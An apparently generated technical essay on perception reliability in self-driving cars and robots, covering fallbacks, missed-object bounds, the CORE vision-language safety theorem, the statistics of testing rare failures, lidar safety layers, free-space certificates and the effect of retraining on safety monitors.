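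False alarms also matter because real failures are rare. If the perception bound fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor raises one false alarm every 10 hours, about 99% of alarms are false. Braking to a stop each time would endanger the traffic behind. A milder first response, such as using a wider error bound and slowing down, makes false alarms less disruptive and leaves more time for a decision.

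The hardest case is a fallback that relies on the perception that has just failed. For example, a lane change is a poor response to a failed camera if only that camera can show whether the next lane is free. ACoFi's safe policy uses the same camera images as the task policy. CoCoNav checks its emergency manoeuvres against the same list of tracked pedestrians as the original path, so neither check accounts for a person missing from the list.

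Braking in a straight line needs less information, though the vehicle may still need to know what is behind it. The vehicle can also store a fallback that it checked while perception was trustworthy. The reachability check in the previous section provides one in every cycle, because it permits an action only if a safe stop is available afterwards. If the next measurement is suspect, the vehicle can ignore it and execute the stored stop. This works only if the monitor reacts within one cycle. If it takes longer, say 0.5 s, the vehicle will have driven past the point where the stored manoeuvre began, so the check must cover 0.5 s of normal driving followed by the stop.

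Suppose perception fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 99% of failures in time, and every uncaught failure causes a collision. If the fallback uses separate sensors and fails one time in 1,000, collisions occur at a rate of

0.001 · (0.01 + 0.99 · 0.001) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

If the fallback shares the faulty perception and therefore fails half the time, the rate is

0.001 · (0.01 + 0.99 · 0.5) = 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

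about 46 times as high. A perfect monitor would barely improve the second figure, since almost all of these collisions happen after a correct alarm.

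## Missed objects and the evidence needed for rare failures

Adaptive bounds and monitors compare what a perception source reported with what the system observed next. If the source never reported an object, there is nothing to compare. Missed objects are therefore harder to bound than distance errors. They are also so rare in a good system that measuring their frequency takes an enormous amount of data.

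### No box to enlarge

If the camera's network misses an obstacle, there is no estimate to widen, so a larger bound doesn't help. The whole-room calibration of Dixit and colleagues covered missed chairs only by enlarging neighbouring boxes to include them. If the network misses the only chair in a room, the calibration can't cover it because there is no box to enlarge.

Engineers can still include missed objects by giving each one an infinite score. With 99 calibration examples and α = 5%, the rank formula selects the 95th smallest score, so up to four of the examples may be missed objects, but a fifth makes the bound infinite. If the bound is finite, the guarantee is a 95% probability that the network detects the obstacle and estimates its distance to within the bound.

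The bound is finite only if the network misses a smaller fraction of objects than α. The camera network that Cao and colleagues tested missed 18.7% of objects within 10 m, so a large calibration set would give it no finite bound at α = 5%.

### Maps that have to account for all space

Software that plans from a list of objects treats any place without a listed object as clear. A free-space map instead lets the vehicle drive only where a measurement has shown the ground to be free. An occupancy map does the same if it marks each grid cell as free, occupied or unknown, and the planner stays out of the unknown cells.

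Suppose the obstacle at 42 m is so dark that it returns no lidar pulses. The next object on the object list is at 120 m, so the list again permits 32 m/s. A free-space map shows the first 42 m as clear, because pulses return from the road there, and everything beyond as unknown. The vehicle must be able to stop within 42 m, which limits it to 18.1 m/s.

The map's reliability depends on its evidence for free space. A lidar pulse that returns from a wall 60 m away has crossed the space in between, which is evidence that its path was clear. A camera network only classifies pixels as road, and it may give the same label to a flat grey object lying on the road. The map then shows the missed object as free space.

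The grid in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* can leave a cell open to the robot even when the software classified some of the points in it as unsafe. The software opens each 20 cm cell if it classified at least half of the observed points there as safe, so four unsafe points out of ten are not enough to close it.

### CORE's limit on missed hazards

That paper's framework, CORE (February 2026), infers its safety rules with a vision-language model, which produces text from images and text. The model identifies the hazards in a camera image, a second network locates them, and a barrier function keeps the robot away from regions such as a wet floor or the gaps in a row of cones. A sensor that measures only geometry would help little here, because a wet floor has the same shape as a dry one.

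CORE's safety theorem concerns hazards that the model fails to name. Let m(r) be a lower bound on the probability that one observation detects an unsafe region at distance r. Let r now be the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe region, and define

D = c/(r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. D grows as the robot approaches the region and equals c/ℓ when it gets there. Suppose the robot starts with a known clear distance around it and takes enough observations, as it moves, to keep the expected value of D at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ. Then

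P(the robot ever enters an unsafe region) ≤ δ.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which applies to a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. When the system enters an unsafe region, D has reached 1/(δ − γ) times the permitted level, so the probability of entering one is at most δ − γ. This bound covers the whole trajectory, so there is no need to add up the risks of separate steps.

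The remaining risk, γ, covers situations in which the model cannot recognise the hazard on any attempt. The lower bound m(r) doesn't have to hold there. CORE's two ways of allowing for related misses are to set aside γ for these situations and to choose a cautious m(r) everywhere else.

The researchers calculated a guarantee for their own robot, which starts with 4 m of clear space, moves at up to 0.35 m/s and needs about 3 s per observation. It therefore makes three observations before it could reach a hazard. On 100 images from the test environments, the model identified the unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time, and the researchers used 75% as a cautious lower bound. They obtained δ = 10%, meaning that at least 90% of trajectories should be safe.

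If the misses are independent, a 25% miss rate per observation means that all three observations miss a hazard 1.6% of the time. If the cause of the first miss persists, all three miss it 25% of the time. According to the main text, γ accounts for a third of the permitted risk, but the calculation in the appendix sets γ to zero, an assumption that is described there as "not conservative". For fully related misses, the appendix gives a guarantee of only 75%. The theorem therefore allows for related misses, but the published figure of 90% makes little use of that allowance. The figure also depends on the observation time. The model's measured reasoning time averaged 4.4 s, which leaves time for only two observations in 4 m.

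In the tests, half the tasks were harmless and the other half led the robot towards a hazard.

| Safety filter | Harmless tasks completed | Dangerous tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Simulation: correct rules supplied in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Simulation: general rules written before deployment | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Simulation: obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
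| Real four-legged robot: CORE | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

CORE was far better than the filters without up-to-date rules. But two failures in 30 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of almost 20%, at 95% confidence, so the tests neither confirm nor refute the 90% guarantee. In one failed trial, the model listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a wet-floor sign visible in the same image. In the simulated failures caused by wrong rules, the model named the hazard in later images, but too late, which for a safety envelope is as bad as not detecting it at all.

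### How much data a small probability needs

A miss probability of 10% per trajectory is far above the 10⁻⁷ per approach that aviation requires. A finite conformal bound needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, where α is the permitted risk, so cutting that risk by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many examples.

Testing a finished system is more demanding still. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

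(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Miss probability to show | Calibration examples for a finite bound, at least | Trials without failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 10 million | about 30 million |

The numbers in the last column are three times as large because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With 999 independent examples and α = 0.1%, the bound is the largest error among them, and there is only a 63% chance that its true miss probability is 0.1% or less. Using the largest error among 2,995 examples raises that chance to 95%.

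One failure in 30 million trials raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers would then need about 47 million trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) cite a similar calculation for complete vehicles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. They add that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. A developer who retrains a perception network every month would therefore have to restart the mileage count each time.

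### Why video frames are not trials

One car could record 30 million frames in a few months, since a camera running at ten frames a second produces that many in 833 hours. But the frames of one encounter with a pedestrian are not separate trials, because misses in successive frames tend to share a cause. If the car encounters ten pedestrians an hour, the recording contains only about 8,300 encounters. Even if the network detects every pedestrian, the upper limit on its miss probability per encounter is 3/8,300, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. Counting each frame as a separate trial would give a limit 3,600 times lower.

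A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what the extra frames are worth. If an encounter lasts m frames and the correlation between the misses in any two of them is ρ, the frames carry as much information about the average miss rate as

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 80 frames and a correlation of 0.5, this is about two. More frames per second hardly change it.

Encounters can also be related, for example if they all happen on the same street or on the same rainy night. Even if they were independent, collecting 30 million of them at ten an hour would take 3 million hours of driving, or almost three and a half years for a hundred vehicles driving day and night.

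### What simulation and hard tests can add

Simulation can cheaply produce millions of encounters in which the true positions are known exactly, but those encounters can all share the same fault. If the simulator renders wet asphalt with too little glare, every simulated rainy night is too easy, and even a million of them don't show how the network performs in real glare.

Deliberately hard tests save trials in a different way. The total miss probability is a sum over conditions,

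P(miss) = Σ P(miss in condition c) · P(condition c).

Suppose dense fog occurs in one of every 1,000 encounters. To show that fog contributes no more than 10⁻⁷ to the total miss probability, engineers have to show a miss probability of 10⁻⁴ within fog, which takes 30,000 successful fog trials instead of 30 million ordinary ones. The shortened test for satellite receivers uses the same idea. The method depends on knowing how often fog occurs, and the total leaves out any condition nobody thought to list. It doesn't reduce the number of trials needed for ordinary conditions, because they make up nearly all encounters.

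*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. It varied cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun over three levels each and combined them with four levels of obstruction, giving 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, such as bushes and graffiti. The average confidence of five detection networks had to reach 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and then stay at or above that level.

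Fog and a low sun degraded detection most, and obstructions delayed it. The scenarios are a good guide to where the networks are weak, but their failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road, because difficult conditions were so common in them. In a third of the first set the sun was below the horizon, and in a third the fog density was 67%. Vassilev and colleagues also ran a smaller number of tests with a real car, which confirmed the general trend.

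The spread of the five networks' confidence scores serves as a rough measure of uncertainty. This measure fails when all five miss an object, because their scores are then all zero and so is the spread. The testers would notice a missed sign because they put it there, but a vehicle in service has no such reference.

### A simple lidar detector alongside the network

Another approach is to add a second detector simple enough that engineers can work out what it will detect without relying on millions of trials. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) adds one to Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software. Apollo's networks handle normal driving, while a separate safety layer groups lidar points into obstacles by their geometry, without classifying them. If this layer finds an obstacle that the vehicle might hit and Apollo has not reported, it applies the emergency brake.

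Earlier work by the same group had derived when this algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle. For the simulated lidar, an obstacle of height y metres at distance x metres is always detectable if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034.

The vehicle can therefore detect low obstacles only when they are close, so it has to drive slowly enough to stop for them. The table combines the rule with the stopping example.

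| Height of obstacle | Certain detection within | Top speed in the stopping example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 9.0 m | 7.3 m/s |
| 0.75 m (back of a car) | 21.2 m | 12.3 m/s |
| 1.7 m (standing adult) | 46.9 m | 19.3 m/s |

The guarantee has three further conditions. The obstacle must be wider than the horizontal gap between lidar beams. It must also not be too close. With one common roof-mounted lidar, the algorithm can't guarantee detection within 6.7 m, so the vehicle needs extra short-range sensors to cover that range. Finally, each pulse must return from the first thing it hits, which fog, smoke and rain can prevent. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues suggest reducing the maximum speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog.

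With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a computing delay of 0.01 s, the calculated safe speed for an obstacle as high as the back of a car was 17.71 m/s. In simulations, a vehicle approached a stationary car at eight speeds and from ten starting distances, with ten runs for each combination. One set of runs simulated Apollo missing the car. Up to 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a vehicle that braked fully from the start, so the only collisions were ones that braking could not have prevented. The safety layer's obstacle detection took 7 ms on average, compared with 69 ms for Apollo's segmentation step. At worst, detection took 38 ms and fault handling took 10 ms. If both delays occurred together, they would exceed the assumed 10 ms and lower the safe speed to about 17.4 m/s.

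The safety layer corrects only for obstacles that Apollo misses. If a deer jumps in front of the vehicle and Apollo doesn't detect it, the layer brakes. Once Apollo reports the deer, the layer releases the brake, even if Apollo's plan leads to a collision. Bansal and colleagues chose this design because their layer cannot judge whether hitting the deer is better than swerving into another car. The layer also doesn't respond to a wet floor or a low kerb. The tests involved a single stationary obstacle in simulation, so they give little evidence of how often the system would brake unnecessarily in traffic.

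### Certificates of free space

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a monitor with its own simple perception is good enough. Snowflakes reflect lidar pulses, just as obstacles do. To avoid braking for snow, a simple monitor might ignore anything that accounts for fewer than 10% of the lidar points ahead, but then it could miss a motorcycle. A monitor with a lower threshold would brake for snow on an empty road. A filter that can distinguish snow from obstacles would make the monitor too complex to verify.

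Their solution is to let the main software do the difficult perception and make it prove the result. For every proposed action, it has to supply a certificate, a selection of lidar points which shows that the path is free. The sensor signs each point cryptographically, so that the main software can choose points but not invent them. The monitor then makes three checks:

- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
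- the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead;
- no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

If the main software misses an obstacle and removes its points as if they were snow, a hole remains where the obstacle is. The third check then fails, and the monitor blocks the action. A missed object that is large enough to leave a hole therefore causes unnecessary caution at worst.

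The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs the checks correctly. They used an automatic prover to confirm, for up to about 100 points, that any object wider than the permitted gap must contain at least one point. On a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor accepted certificates when confetti simulated falling snow and the road was otherwise clear. It rejected them when the researchers made the main software filter out plastic cables that represented fallen branches. The researchers give no error rates for these tests, and the car did not yet use signed points.

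The proof covers only objects that exceed both a minimum width and a minimum height. A tall, thin post or a sloping bar could fit between the lidar points. The permitted gaps also have to grow with distance. The test car's lidar has 16 rows of beams 2° apart, so the rows are about 1 m apart at 30 m, which is the example's stopping distance at 15 m/s. A shorter object could lie between two rows. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it stops for both.

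Bansal and colleagues object that this kind of monitor can act only after the main software has finished, whereas theirs runs in parallel and is faster. A certificate also fails if the main software has a fault, even when the road is clear. But it does check the action the vehicle is about to take, which the safety layer beside Apollo does not.

### When training weakens the monitor

With a simple monitor in place, it is tempting to test the two parts separately. If the controller would cause c crashes per kilometre alone and the monitor prevents a share s of them, the combined rate is

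c(1 − s).

After retraining, a developer might measure only the new c and keep the old s. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this is valid. They trained one end-to-end neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. A separate monitor without learned components used lidar to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios, with four levels of traffic. The researchers then replayed the drives with the monitor active for the last two seconds before each crash.

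The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

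Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed less often than the second at every traffic level, but with the monitor active it crashed more often. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. If the monitor had prevented the same share of crashes as it did for the second version, the fifth would have averaged 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174.

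The effect does not always occur. The fifth version was safer than the first, both with and without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues call their result a "proof of existence" and don't claim that such reversals are common. Their car still drove very badly, and they studied only one training history. The replay also left out crashes that the monitor might cause by braking when it should not.

The same thing could happen to a perception network and a simple lidar detector. Suppose retraining halves the network's misses, but only by eliminating misses of large obstacles that the lidar would have detected anyway. The combined system then misses as many obstacles as before. Whether two channels fail independently therefore depends on the version of each, and a new version of either one requires a new joint test.

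### What the safety case has to contain

No affordable road test can directly show a miss probability of 10⁻⁷, so developers have to combine several kinds of evidence. They usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with tests, analysis or proof. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera network fails to recognise a pedestrian. Under this standard, developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios as well as testing known ones. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to develop them.

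A safety case for the vehicle in the stopping example would need the camera network's miss rate per encounter in each condition, and how often those conditions occur on the vehicle's routes. For the lidar detector, it would need the smallest obstacle the detector is certain to find at each speed, and evidence that the vehicle slows down when fog invalidates that figure. It would also need a measurement of how often the installed versions of the network and the detector miss the same object at the same time.
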